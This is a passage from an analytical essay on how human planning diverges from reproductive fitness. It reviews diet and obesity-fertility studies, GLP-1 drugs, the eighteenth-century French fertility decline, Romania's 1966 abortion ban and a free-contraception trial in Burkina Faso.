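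Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, ran a longer trial, UPDATE, with people who lived at home. They recruited 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. Each was to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, in random order. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating advice, and participants could again eat as much as they wanted.

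Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Their reported control over cravings improved about twice as much on the minimally processed diet. But that diet was apparently harder to stick to. Of the twelve people who dropped out, ten left during the minimally processed diet and none during the ultra-processed one. Participants also rated the minimally processed diet worse for flavour and for the work of preparing it.

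In both trials the researchers planned the menus, so the participants had less planning to do than usual. Dicken and colleagues note that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all the official recommendations, and nearly 70% follow fewer than half of them. Eating well may be much easier when somebody else has chosen the food. UPDATE can't show how much easier, because it had no group that kept to its usual diet.

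### What overeating costs in children

Overeating counts as divergence from evolutionary fitness only if it reduces the number of descendants, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it harms health. Heart disease at sixty, for example, is a serious harm, but most people have had all their children by then.

The smallest estimates come from *Associations between health behaviours, fertility and reproductive outcomes*, which used data from a large Norwegian study of mothers, fathers and children. Each additional unit of body mass index (BMI) was associated with 0.004 fewer children for women and 0.006 fewer for men. If the relationship is linear, a woman with a BMI of 35 would have 0.04 fewer children than a woman with a BMI of 25, and a man 0.06 fewer. That BMI difference is about 29 kg for someone 1.70 metres tall. The heavier woman would also take about 18 days longer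 to conceive.

But the Norwegian study recruited families through pregnancies, so it largely leaves out people who never had a child, and obesity may affect fertility mainly by leaving people childless. *BMI in childhood and adolescence is associated with impaired reproductive function* followed Finnish women born in 1966 until they were 50. Among the 4,382 who had tried to become pregnant, those who had been obese as adolescents were more likely to be infertile and to remain childless, whether or not they had married, which suggests that having fewer dates isn't the whole explanation.

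American studies have found similar results. *Association between childhood obesity and infertility in later life* reviews one that followed young adults from 1981 to 2004. Obese women in that study were less likely to have any children, and obese men were less likely to have a first or a second child. Biology probably accounts for part of this. *The Influence of Diet on Fertility* reports that, compared with women of recommended weight, the risk of infertility from ovulation disorders was 2.35 times as high for obese women and 1.38 times as high for underweight women. Obesity is also associated with infertility in men.

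All these figures are associations, and some could be misleading. Turner, Powell and colleagues (2024) object in *Impact of BMI on fertility in an otherwise healthy population* that earlier research had not excluded other medical conditions that might explain the link. *The causal effect of number of children on later-life overweight and obesity* found that having three or more children instead of two raises a woman's BMI in later life, so a study that weighs women only after they have had their children could underestimate how much obesity reduces the number of children women have.

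Suppose, for illustration, that obesity leaves five more women in every hundred childless and that each would otherwise have had two children. The loss would be 0.1 children per obese woman, or about 0.14 after adding the Norwegian figure. Even if the true number were twice as high, it would be small compared with a gap of several children per woman. Yudkowsky's chain from chocolate to fewer children may well hold on average, but its last link is weak, and eating one cookie would barely reduce a deliberate fitness maximizer's fitness. Sweet food shows clearly how a proxy can diverge from nutrition, but it is a poor example of lost fitness, especially compared with a mayfly that loses all her eggs.

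### Diets and appetite drugs

People can also plan against a drive. In his essay on superstimuli, Yudkowsky says that humans are unusually good at foreseeing when a tempting act will do harm, but have only a limited ability to resist it. He suspects that ancestors with too much willpower starved themselves as a sacrifice to the gods. He also treats willpower as a supply of mental energy that runs out, an idea that has replicated poorly. Still, refusing food takes effort, and dieters have to do it again every few hours.

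GLP-1 medicines such as Ozempic and Wegovy reduce the need for that effort. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and work mainly by acting on the brain to suppress appetite. About one in eight Americans has started taking them, according to The Ezra Klein Show's *GLP-1s and the ‘Wild West’ of Wellness* (2026).

The effect is much larger than that of the diets in UPDATE, though the trials lasted longer. In 2021 John Wilding and colleagues reported on 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese and received weekly injections of either semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, or a placebo. Both groups also received advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9% of its weight and the placebo group 2.4%. The researchers followed some of the participants for a year after treatment ended, and those who had taken the drug regained about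 two-thirds of the weight they had lost, which suggests that the drive had come back.

Someone on the drug makes one planned decision a week and has fewer temptations to refuse in between. Sucralose can serve a similar purpose. A dieter who chooses a diet cola is deliberately getting sweetness without the energy, so sucralose is an odd example of people being misled by their tastes. Few people take the drug or choose diet cola in order to have more children, so any gain in fitness is a side effect, and probably a small one.

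How much planning contributes to the gap here depends on whose planning we remove. Without manufacturers' planning, there would be no candy bars, and most of the overeating would probably disappear. If only the eaters stopped planning their diets, nobody would count calories or take semaglutide, and the gap would probably widen. So the share of the gap due to eaters' own planning may well be negative.

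## The fertility decline in France before modern contraceptives

French couples began to limit births on purpose in the second half of the eighteenth century, about 200 years before the contraceptive pill. Their case is a good test of how far people can diverge from reproductive fitness when they plan ahead but have very little contraceptive technology.

The French decline was the first national example of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. The death rate usually falls first, so the population grows quickly until the birth rate falls too. Sweden roughly followed this pattern, but in France the two rates fell almost together, as the demographer Ansley Coale explains in *The Demographic Transition* (1984).

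Even before the transition, women had far fewer children than they could have had. Coale measures fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of births a woman would have over her life at one year's age-specific birth rates. It ranged from 4.1 in Denmark to 6.2 in India in the pre-industrial populations he examined. He calculates that it would have exceeded 10 if the married women of seventeenth-century French Canada had married as early as women in India did. Western European women first married at 23 to 28 on average, and at least one in ten never married. These customs kept births down without any couple having to decide how many children to have.

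### When births fell

Parish registers list baptisms, marriages and burials, but researchers have to link the entries into families to count a couple's children. The French demographer Louis Henry and his coworkers did this for 40 rural parishes, part of a larger survey that covered 1670 to 1829, according to *Modeling the Age Pattern of Fertility* (2023). Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, instead used family trees posted on a genealogy website. He kept 31,553 people whose trees also recorded siblings, because a tree with only direct ancestors doesn't show family size.

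In Blanc's genealogical data, French fertility started falling around 1760. It dropped from 4.5 children per woman to 3.5 in about forty years, while women in England were having almost six. Genealogists may overlook people who left no descendants, but Blanc's English figures closely match an independent series from parish records, so the bias is probably small. Neil Cummins, using French parish data, put the start of the decline at 1776.

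France was an unlikely place for the fertility decline to begin. It was poorer than England, its literacy rate was half as high, and about half of French children died before age five.

Hardly any province outside France saw a sustained decline in fertility before 1870, and half of Europe's provinces began theirs between 1890 and 1920. In England, completed cohort fertility, the average number of children women had by the end of their reproductive years, fell from about five for women born around 1830 to about two for those born around 1900 (Henderson, *Endogenous fertility in pre-transition England*, 2025).

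### Withdrawal and other old methods

In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man" had reached the French countryside. He meant withdrawal, which Blanc considers the most important method of the time. The Bible, the Talmud and medieval Islamic law all mention it. Condoms made of linen or animal intestines existed but were expensive and uncommon.

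*With the Help of Kin?* lists prolonged breastfeeding, abstinence, withdrawal and, less commonly, abortion as the usual means of limiting births in north-west Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Having sex less often also reduces births. Henderson calculates from an existing model that going from twice a week to once a week lengthens the expected time between births by 61%.

Couples could also have limited births by marrying later, but Blanc finds that the age of marriage rose only slightly during the French decline. Lesthaeghe writes in *The Unfolding Story of the Second Demographic Transition* that in the West as a whole, people married younger and more often as they began to control births within marriage.

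Knowledge of these methods was patchy. Francis Place, who wrote one of England's earliest pamphlets in favour of family planning, had fathered 15 children. He claimed birth control had never occurred to him until a colleague brought contraceptive sponges from France in 1818. Other people had heard of withdrawal but believed it caused idiocy. Coale suspects that a new skill in preventing births was spreading in the late nineteenth century, because births fell outside marriage as well as inside it. The wish to avoid an illegitimate child was presumably not new.

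Withdrawal depends directly on planning. Each time a couple has sex, the man has to act on a prediction about pregnancy at the moment when his sexual drive is strongest. In that respect, withdrawal is more like sticking to a diet than getting a contraceptive implant.

### Finding intention in a parish register

Registers don't record what couples wanted, so demographers have to infer it. Henry used the term "natural fertility" for fertility without deliberate birth control, which can be lower than the biological maximum. A woman who breastfeeds each child for three years will have fewer children, but if she does this after every birth, she is not aiming at a particular number. Henry looked for couples who changed their behaviour once they had as many children as they wanted. Demographers call this change parity-specific control, where parity is the number of children a woman has had.

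The simplest sign that women stopped having children on purpose is a last birth well before the age of about 40. That was the usual age at last birth in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century European parishes, and it is similar in modern populations without contraception. In rural Aragón, the share of households that stopped unusually early rose from about 10% before the fertility transition to more than 50% in its later stages, according to *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*. In France, Blanc finds no significant change in the time between births, so couples seem to have had fewer children mostly by stopping earlier.

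Coale and James Trussell turned this idea into a formula:

$$r(a) = M\,n(a)\,e^{m\,v(a)}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the fertility of married women at age $a$, and $n(a)$ is the natural-fertility rate at that age. $M$ scales the whole curve up or down, while $v(a)$ is a fixed pattern that becomes more negative with age. A high $m$ therefore means that older wives, who already have children, have unusually few more. Barbara Okun's simulations showed that $m$ could stay close to zero, which is taken to indicate natural fertility, even when 40% of couples were limiting their families effectively.

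The formula also assumes that the populations used to set $n(a)$ did not practise birth control. Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2020), in *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations*, avoided this assumption by studying what couples did after having twins. Couples with no plan should end up with one more birth on average than similar couples who had a single baby, but those who want a certain number of surviving children can make up for the twins by having fewer births later.

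They still need some extra births, because twins die more often. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the shares of twins and single babies who survive to age 14, a couple with a target needs $2(1-\theta_t/\theta_s)$ extra births after having twins. The exception is when the twins arrive in what was meant to be the last pregnancy, which adds exactly one birth. With $\phi$ for the probability of that, the expected number of extra births is

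$$2\left(1-\frac{\theta_t}{\theta_s}\right)(1-\phi)+\phi$$

In France before 1789, 71% of single babies and 47% of twins survived to age 14, and families averaged 5.3 births. With these numbers, the formula gives about 0.73. The observed figure was 1.02, almost exactly the value expected if no families had a target.

| Population | Extra births if every family had a target | Extra births observed | Standard error |
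|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, marriages before 1830 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| France, before 1789 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| France, after 1800 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| England, marriages before 1880 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| England, births 1900–1949 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The French result for the years after 1800 is weak evidence about whether couples aimed for a particular family size. So many twins died that couples with a target would have needed nearly one extra birth anyway.

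The result for the years before 1789 seems to conflict with Blanc's date of 1760, but the margin of error is wide enough that both could be right. At 95% confidence, Clark and colleagues can rule out only that more than 35% of French families were limiting their births. Their sample also starts in 1670 and comes from rural villages, so it could easily fail to show that a minority limited births for a few decades.

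### Spacing before stopping

A couple can also limit births by waiting longer between them. *Pathways to Low Fertility* accepts Henry's view that stopping is evidence of birth control, but objects that other demographers later treated it as the only form. They did so because their historical records couldn't reveal other forms.

Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2017) argued in *Malthus in the Bedroom* that English couples had deliberately spaced births for three centuries before the country's fertility transition. Clark and Cummins replied that the statistical method had produced the result, which Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf disputed in *Further Evidence of Within-Marriage Fertility Control in Pre-Transitional England*. Long birth intervals are hard to interpret because breastfeeding also lengthens them by suppressing ovulation. Historians generally assume that breastfeeding was the main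 influence on English birth intervals between about 1550 and 1870 (*Infant-feeding practices and infant survival by familial wealth in London, 1752–1812*).

Henderson found a better test in a lottery that a London charity held from 1758 to 1872. Unmarried women drew tickets, and the winner received £100 if she married within six months. Winners married earlier by luck, so under natural fertility they should have had more children. But among 103 women, age at marriage had almost no effect on the number of children they had by 35. Henderson concludes that those who married early spaced their births more widely.

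But his estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error includes a loss of about 0.4 children for each year of delay, roughly what women would lose if they gave birth every two and a half years. He also had to fill in births that seemed to be missing from the records. The lottery makes early spacing plausible but doesn't show how common it was. If it was common, planning had already reduced family size before the French decline, and the drop of one child per woman understates the effect of planning.

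### Coale's three preconditions

If people had known about withdrawal since antiquity, something other than ignorance must have kept most of them from using it to stop having children. In 1973 Coale proposed three preconditions for a lasting fall in fertility. Birth control must be within "the calculus of conscious choice", couples must see an advantage in having fewer children, and they must have effective methods.

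N-IUSSP's *Cognition-driven demographic transition* treats Coale's condition about conscious choice as a matter of cognition. Coale explained it as people considering a decision about family size morally and socially acceptable. These requirements differ, because a couple can know how to avoid another child and still believe that doing so is a sin.

The preconditions come from the Princeton European Fertility Project, which spent twenty years tracing the decline in fertility across about 700 provinces. The researchers compared the births of married women with those of the Hutterites, a religious group that prohibited contraception. Marital fertility at least halved in almost every province, and once the decline started, it continued without major reversals.

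Researchers had expected births to fall earliest where people were more educated, more urban and less likely to lose a child. This was true in some countries, but no list of such conditions predicted when the decline would begin in a given province. Births fell early in Lot-et-Garonne, a rural département in south-western France with high infant mortality, which was among the first places to see the decline. In industrial England, the decline started after 1870.

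Fertility fell so far in Lot-et-Garonne that its population shrank by a quarter between 1830 and 1900, although people were not moving away. Coale conjectured that small groups had taken up birth control many times in the past and then died out, and his colleague John Hajnal compared this to a lethal mutation. Unlike a mutation, however, birth control can be copied from neighbours, so it can keep spreading even if those who use it leave fewer children.

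### Religion, land and imitation

Blanc argues that French couples began limiting births when the Catholic Church, which condemned withdrawal, lost influence over them. In Provence, 13% of wills used secular language in the 1690s and more than 80% did just before the Revolution. For the whole country, he measures how religious each district still was by the share of its priests who refused in 1791 to swear loyalty to the state, as the revolutionary government required.

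Where the share of priests who refused was ten percentage points higher, the fertility decline came about ten years later. After 1760, people born in districts where every priest refused had about one more child than those born where none did. Before 1760 the difference was not significant, so the religious districts had not always had larger families.

The oath came three decades after births began to fall, and some other local condition might have affected both religion and family size. To test for this, Blanc compared people born in the same district whose parents came from different districts. Those whose parents came from more religious districts still had more children, and the difference was nearly as large as in the main comparison. Local conditions are therefore an unlikely explanation, although parents may have passed on other attitudes along with their faith.

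Couples also had economic reasons to limit births. In 1793 the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among all their children, including daughters. Many families farmed plots that would not support a household if they were split. Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026), in *Revolutionary Transition*, estimate that the reforms reduced completed fertility by 0.5 children. They compared women still young enough to have children in 1793 with women who were too old, both in places where the law changed the local custom and in places where it didn't. The reforms can't explain why births began falling before the Revolution, but they probably explain part of the sharper fall afterwards. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, argue that marriage and inheritance customs affect how fast fertility declines.

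Elsewhere in Europe, there is good evidence that people learned from those who spoke their language. One of Coale's students, William Leasure, coloured a map of Spain by marital fertility in 1911. A professor of Spanish who saw the map without labels took it for a map of languages. In Belgium, fertility fell faster in French-speaking Wallonia than in Flanders. Within France, though, Blanc finds that a region's linguistic distance from French had no clear effect on when its fertility fell, once he accounts for religion and other differences.

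I think these explanations are compatible. A weaker Church made birth control acceptable, the inheritance law made small families more advantageous, and neighbours could pass on both the method and the idea. Blanc's own results point to a combination, because religion had a larger effect in densely populated départements, where couples may have wanted fewer children already.

### Calculation and custom

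Couples who changed their plans after the inheritance reform were apparently responding to consequences for their own children and land. The children of migrants, who had families of the size typical in their parents' districts, seem to have been following a norm. These two motives are often hard to separate. Coale imagines a housewife who hears that her neighbour's husband "takes care" and has not lost his mind. She may be copying her neighbour, but she has also learned that the method is safe.

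No study measures how much of the French decline came from calculation and how much from norms. My guess is that norms largely determined when fertility began to fall in a region, since provinces with similar economies started decades apart, and that calculation had more influence on how much couples limited births.

Even couples who took their ideal family size entirely from their neighbours had to plan to achieve it. Their sexual desire did not weaken after the third child, and a norm of small families prevents pregnancies only if people act on it. So most of the fall of about one child per woman between 1760 and 1800 probably depended on planning. French villagers used withdrawal, and modern contraceptives later made such plans easier to carry out. The fall in births does not by itself show that the villagers left fewer descendants.

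## Contraception banned in Romania and given free in Burkina Faso

French couples reduced their families by about one child with little more than withdrawal, which suggests that wanting a small family matters more than having a good method. We can test this with two later cases. Romania's government took birth control away from people who wanted few children in 1966, and researchers in Burkina Faso gave it free to people who wanted many between 2018 and 2021. If the wish matters more than the method, births should soon fall again after a ban, and free contraceptives should hardly change the number of births.

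### Decree 770

Romania legalized abortion in 1957 but restricted modern contraceptives, so abortion became the main method of birth control. By the mid-1960s women were having about 1.1 million abortions a year. *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, by Horga, Gerdts and Potts, reports that this came to an average of 3.9 per woman over her lifetime, the highest figure ever recorded. There were about four abortions for every live birth, and the total fertility rate had fallen to 1.9.

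In October 1966, Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770 to increase births. The decree, which came without warning (Köksal, 2026), banned abortion except for women over 45 (42 in some accounts), women who already had four children, women whose health was at risk, and victims of rape or incest. The government also stopped importing contraceptives and cut domestic production to a minimum.

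The decree is a useful test because it came as a surprise. Women in early pregnancy that autumn had conceived while abortion was still legal, and couples had no time to change their minds about how many children they wanted. The change in births the following year therefore came mostly from losing access to legal abortion.

Romania's total fertility rate nearly doubled, from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967, according to Pop-Eleches (2009), *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*. So access to birth control mattered a great deal at first. But the rate had fallen to 2.9 by 1970 and to 2.2 by the early 1980s, although the ban was still in force. Horga and colleagues attribute the fall to women gradually finding illegal abortions and smuggled contraceptives.

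### What women did instead

Romania's maternal death rate was similar to its neighbours' in 1966, but by the late 1980s illegal abortions had raised it to ten times that of any other country in Europe. In 1989 it was 169 deaths per 100,000 live births, 147 of them from unsafe abortions. Deaths from other complications of pregnancy and birth kept falling throughout the ban.

The government made it even harder to avoid a birth. In *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, the demographer Lyman Stone (2026) describes police abducting women for regular internal examinations so that the state would know who was pregnant. In the mid-1980s the government raised the number of children a woman needed for a legal abortion from four to five and monitored pregnant women more closely. Births rose again, but only slightly. Women who risked prison, injury and death to avoid having another child evidently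 felt strongly about not having one.

Abortion also requires less self-control than withdrawal does, because a woman can decide on it weeks after sex. Without legal abortion, couples who hadn't planned ahead lost the method that worked for them, which may partly explain why births rose so much in 1967.

Ceaușescu's government fell in December 1989, and its successor legalized abortion within days. Pop-Eleches counted monthly births in census data. Doctors generally perform abortions in the first three months of pregnancy, so a woman already four months pregnant in December would still have the baby. If the new law reduced births, the drop should have started about six months after legalization. Births fell abruptly by about 30% in July 1990, with no apparent trend before or after.

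Communism ended at the same moment, and births fell across Eastern Europe as economies shrank. To separate the effect of legal abortion from that of the economy, Pop-Eleches compared Romania with neighbouring Moldova, where most people are ethnically Romanian and abortion was legal throughout. By 1999 Moldova's output per person was 31% of its 1989 level, against 76% in Romania, so hardship alone should have reduced births more in Moldova. Births fell in both countries, but significantly more in Romania.

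The same data show that after the ban ended, births fell but pregnancies rose, by about 1.5 per woman over a lifetime at current rates. Under the ban, couples had evidently taken more trouble to avoid pregnancy than they did once abortion was legal and safe. Some women interviewed in 1993 may not have reported illegal abortions, which would exaggerate the rise, but the numbers they reported closely match official estimates for the years of the ban.

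Over the next twenty years, contraceptives became widely available and Romanian women switched methods again, from abortion to contraception. Abortions fell from 163.6 per 1,000 women in 1990 to 10.1 in 2010. The total fertility rate dropped to 1.4 by 1993–94 and then stayed at about 1.3. Horga and colleagues conclude that contraceptives reduced the need for abortion without reducing births any further.

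### Who could get around the ban

Some people found a substitute more easily than others. Pop-Eleches calculated total fertility rates by women's level of schooling, for the last two years of the ban and for 1991–92.

| Schooling | 1988–1989 | 1991–1992 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 3.22 | 2.10 | 1.12 |
| Secondary | 1.93 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| University | 1.41 | 1.02 | 0.39 |

Women with a university education had only 1.41 children on average under Romania's ban, one of the strictest in Europe. Women with only primary schooling had more than twice as many, and their births fell most when the ban ended, by 35%, compared with 28% in the other two educational groups. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, so roughly half of it had come from unequal access to ways of preventing births. The rest presumably came from differences in how many children women wanted.

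It is unclear from the data what gave educated women the advantage. The results hardly changed when Pop-Eleches took household amenities, region and urban residence into account, even though money and city life would both make it easier to find a willing doctor. Educated women may have known more about avoiding pregnancy. Under the ban, a woman who planned to have two children but had few alternatives could end up with three or four.

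The number of alternatives also seems to matter when comparing countries. Romania had restricted nearly every modern method of birth control at once. Pop-Eleches cites research finding that legalizing abortion reduced births by about 10% in other Eastern European countries. In the United States, where the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationally in 1973, legalization reduced births by less than 5%.

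### Annual births and lifetime births

The total fertility rate is calculated from births in a single year, so it can change a lot even when the number of children each woman eventually has stays the same. Suppose every woman has two children, one at 24 and one at 28. The rate is then 2 every year. One year a ban takes couples by surprise, and women aged 26 and 27 have their second child early. The rate for that year is 4, because it adds first births among 24-year-olds to second births among women aged 26, 27 and 28. If younger couples find another method of birth control and go back to waiting until 28, the rate drops to 1 for two years, since the women reaching 28 already have their second child. It then returns to 2, and every woman has still had exactly two children.

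To find out whether Romanian women ended up with larger families, researchers have to count the children of women past childbearing age, as Pop-Eleches did with the 1992 census. Women born around 1930 were in their late thirties when the ban took effect, while those born around 1950 spent almost all their fertile years under it. The younger women had about 0.4 more children on average, although rising incomes and more schooling would normally have led them to have fewer.

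He used Hungary, where birth control remained easy to get, to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Romania has a large Hungarian minority in Transylvania, which belonged to the same empire as Hungary until 1918. Among Hungarian women in the two countries, family size followed a similar trend for those born before 1930 and diverged for those born later. Measured against Hungary, the ban added about 0.5 children per woman, an increase of 25%. That is less than a third of the jump in the annual rate between 1966 and 1967.

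Others doubt that even this much of the increase lasted. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, argue that policies to raise births can change annual figures greatly without much effect on lifetime family size, citing Romania as one example. They compare it with Bulgaria, another communist country, where annual birth rates were similar to Romania's both before and after the ban. Completed cohort fertility was already higher in Romania at the start of their data, and the gap did not widen much while the decree was in force. They point out that a woman who had an unplanned child in 1968 could still avoid a later one and finish with the family size she wanted (quoted in *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution). The Romanian historians Dumanescu and Bolovan likewise conclude that by the end of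 communism the level and pattern of fertility had come very close to those before 1966.

Stone disagrees. He objects that Geruso and Spears use a single comparison country and take their annual and lifetime figures from different sources. He also objects that they treat whole cohorts as either exposed to the decree or not, when a ban affects a woman of 20 much more than one of 43. His own calculation weights each year of exposure by how easily women of that age conceive, and compares Romania with an average of nearby countries. The women most exposed to the ban had the highest completed fertility of any country in his comparison. Among younger women, family size fell as exposure declined, though he admits that the match isn't exact.

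Stone also reports that between 1966 and 1970 the rate of first births rose by only 4%, while second births rose by 54%, third births by 165% and fourth births by 208%. We would expect this pattern if couples had been using abortion to stop after one or two children. Fifth births also rose by 53%, even though women with four children could still get a legal abortion. Stone attributes this rise to larger child benefits. Some of it could also be because more women were having a fourth child in those years, so more could go on to have a fifth.

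If he is right about the money, part of the rise in lifetime births wasn't due to the ban. Pop-Eleches describes the payments as very small, with a one-off grant of about a month's wages and an extra $3 a month for each child. But Stone adds up taxes and benefits and finds that the yearly financial advantage of having a child rose from about 2% to 7% of output per person.

The ban seems likely to have caused some lasting increase in births. If it had only changed their timing, the annual rate should have dropped below its normal level after the spike, as in the example with 28-year-olds. Instead, Romania's rate stayed above the average for Hungary, Bulgaria and Russia for most of the next twenty years. Timing could explain that only if women had kept having children at younger and younger ages. The increase was probably a few tenths of a child per woman, with 0.5 near the top of the plausible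 range. In a 1975 survey, Romanians wanted 2.22 children on average. They may have had reason to overstate the number under a dictator who demanded births, but the annual rate did fall to about that level with the help of illegal methods.

### Free contraceptives in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso, in West Africa, had a total fertility rate of 4.8 in 2018, down from 6.7 in 1970. Governments and aid agencies often attribute the region's high fertility to a lack of affordable contraception. They cite surveys in which many women say they don't want a child soon but use no modern contraception, a situation demographers call "unmet need". If they are right, free contraceptives should reduce births considerably.

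Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, ran a randomized trial in Burkina Faso with 14,545 rural households in five villages near each of 100 public health centres. In half of the areas, women received vouchers that covered the full cost of contraception at the local centre, including consultations and the removal of implants. In the other half, the vouchers gave a 10% discount. An implant, the most popular method, cost about $5 to insert, a serious expense where half of the rural population lives on $250 a year or less.

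After three years, 62% of the women with the discount had given birth, and the share was 1.7 percentage points lower among women with free contraception, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than 4.1 points. Voucher use rose from 14% of women to 17%, but the share who used modern contraception at any time during the trial was about 53% in both groups. Most of those who used the free vouchers would apparently have paid for contraceptives anyway.

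Dupas and colleagues also looked at the women who should have benefited most. They found no significant reduction in births among women with an unmet need for contraception, or among the 41% of women who had said at the start that they could not afford it. The largest estimate was for women living within two kilometres of a health centre, who were 3.2 percentage points less likely to give birth and 6.4 points more likely to use contraception. Neither result is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of groups tested. Still, free contraception may be of little use to women who live far from a health centre.

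The trial also included efforts to change people's beliefs about large families. Some villages held public debates on the merits of modern contraception and on whether it is better to have many children or to invest more in a few. At the end, everyone present voted in secret and the organizers announced the results by age and sex, in case people wrongly assumed that all their neighbours favoured large families. Other villages watched a 30-minute film of villagers having the same arguments, and some couples watched it at home.

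Another group of households received figures showing how far child mortality had fallen. Parents who expect to lose children may have extra ones as insurance, and women in the trial guessed on average that 20% of children would die before age five, about twice the true rate. None of these measures reduced births, with or without free contraception. But the mortality figures barely changed people's beliefs, though almost everyone said they understood them. The trial therefore can't show whether parents would have fewer children if they felt surer that their children would survive.

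Dupas and colleagues prefer the explanation that people wanted large families. Women in the trial wanted six children on average, and men wanted nine. At the start, the women had had an average of 3.5 pregnancies, and 92% wanted another child. Asked about old age, 81% of women and 74% of men said they could not cope without their children's support. Parents also compared each child to a lottery ticket, since only a few would earn enough to send money home.

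Almost a third of the women in the Burkina Faso trial were using modern contraception before it began. 35% wanted a child within two years, and many of the others were presumably trying to space their births. They already had the means to do so or could buy them. The trial is therefore not an exact reversal of the Romanian ban, which removed almost every legal method, because the comparison group in Burkina Faso kept its existing access and only paid more than the women who were offered free contraception.

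Three years is also a short time to judge family size. Dupas and colleagues estimate that thirty years of free contraception would lower lifetime births by at most 0.34 per woman. That upper limit isn't far below the 0.5 children that Pop-Eleches attributes to the Romanian decree, but it is a much smaller share of family size, about 6% of six children compared with 25% in Romania.

### Programmes that lowered births

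Some family planning programmes have reduced births by more than this. The best-known began in 1977 in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, where workers delivered contraceptives to women at home. The organizers chose one block of villages for the programme and a neighbouring block for comparison. They didn't assign villages at random, but the two areas had similar fertility beforehand. By 1989 the comparison area had the same services.

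The programme had a large effect on annual births at first. *Causes of Maternal Mortality Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh* gives a total fertility rate in 1979 of 4.9 in the programme area and 6.9 in the comparison area. By 2005 the rates were 2.7 and 2.8. In *Thirty-five years later*, Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021) followed 1,820 women from both areas and found a smaller difference in lifetime births. Women born between 1950 and 1961, who were in their teens and twenties when the programme began, had 0.67 fewer births than similar women in the comparison area. For women born earlier or later, the difference was about half a child.

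Here too, the annual figures exaggerated the change in family size, although the comparison women also gained access to contraceptives while many were still young enough to use them. The programme included health care for children, which kept more of them alive, so the difference of 0.67 births overstates the difference in surviving children.

Half a child is also a small part of the decline in Bangladesh, where the total fertility rate fell from 6.9 in 1970 to 2.0 in 2019. *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health* (Lam, 2021) attributes rapid declines like this one to several causes, including lower child mortality, more schooling for women, the growth of cities and better access to family planning. Someone who brings contraceptives to the door may be meeting a wish for fewer children that is already spreading. She may also be helping to spread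 it by persuading the people she visits. The Matlab programme combined supply and persuasion, so its results can't separate their effects.

Other successes mainly involved the spacing of births. *The causal effect of a family planning intervention on women's contraceptive use* (Karra, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,143 women in Malawi who were pregnant or had just given birth when they were recruited. Half of them got counselling, free transport to a clinic, free contraception and treatment for side effects. Two years later, their use of contraception was 5.9 percentage points higher than the other women's, and their risk of a new pregnancy was 43.5% lower. Most women with a small baby probably don't want another at once, so the programme reached them when they had a use for it. They may still have just as many children in the end.

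A programme in Pakistan appealed to the same wish. Previous campaigns there had urged couples to have fewer children, and contraceptive use had hardly risen for a decade. The new one recommended longer gaps between births. Naz and Acharya (2021), in *The Effect of Reframing the Goals of Family Planning Programs*, compared children born to the same mothers before and after the programme began, and found that the average gap grew by 2.4 months. They suggest that spacing births makes more sense to Pakistani couples than limiting family size. In Ethiopia, a project that only offered contraceptives on credit had no significant effect on births over three years.

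### The wish and the method

Contraception helps people who want fewer children to have fewer, and it has little effect on people who don't. In Romania, most couples wanted about two children. Losing their usual method of birth control led to hundreds of thousands of unplanned births, until couples found substitutes that brought birth rates down again. In Burkina Faso, where women wanted six children, free contraception changed very little.

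Access to contraception still matters at the margin, as it did for less educated women in Romania and, more happily, for the women of Matlab. A cheap and reliable method helps people who only weakly want to avoid pregnancy, or who face obstacles each time they try to. It may also determine which partner's wish prevails. Ashraf, Field and Lee (2016), in *Can We Talk in Private (About Family Planning)?*, report that women who received contraceptive vouchers privately were more likely to use them than women whose husbands took part. Men in Burkina Faso wanted three more children than women did, so a couple's plan may often be an agreement that one partner dislikes.

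Social pressure can also stop people who want fewer children from using contraception. In a separate experiment in Burkina Faso, eight of 16 local radio stations broadcast an intensive family planning campaign. *The Media or the Message* (2023) reports that modern contraceptive use in the areas those eight stations served rose by 5.9 percentage points from 29.5%, far more than free vouchers achieved. But women who received a radio in areas without the campaign became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception. According to *Media, Social Pressure, and Combating Misinformation* (2023), this happened mainly among women who had wanted fewer children, which fits the idea that ordinary programmes increased the pressure on them to conform.

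The evidence from Romania and Burkina Faso doesn't show where the wish for small families comes from. Ceaușescu's decree is a good test of how much the means of limiting births matter, because it changed them suddenly and left the wish much as it was. Romanians had come to want small families during two decades of economic growth, longer schooling and more paid work for women, and the ban gives no way of telling those influences apart. The researchers in Burkina Faso did try to change how many children people wanted, but failed.

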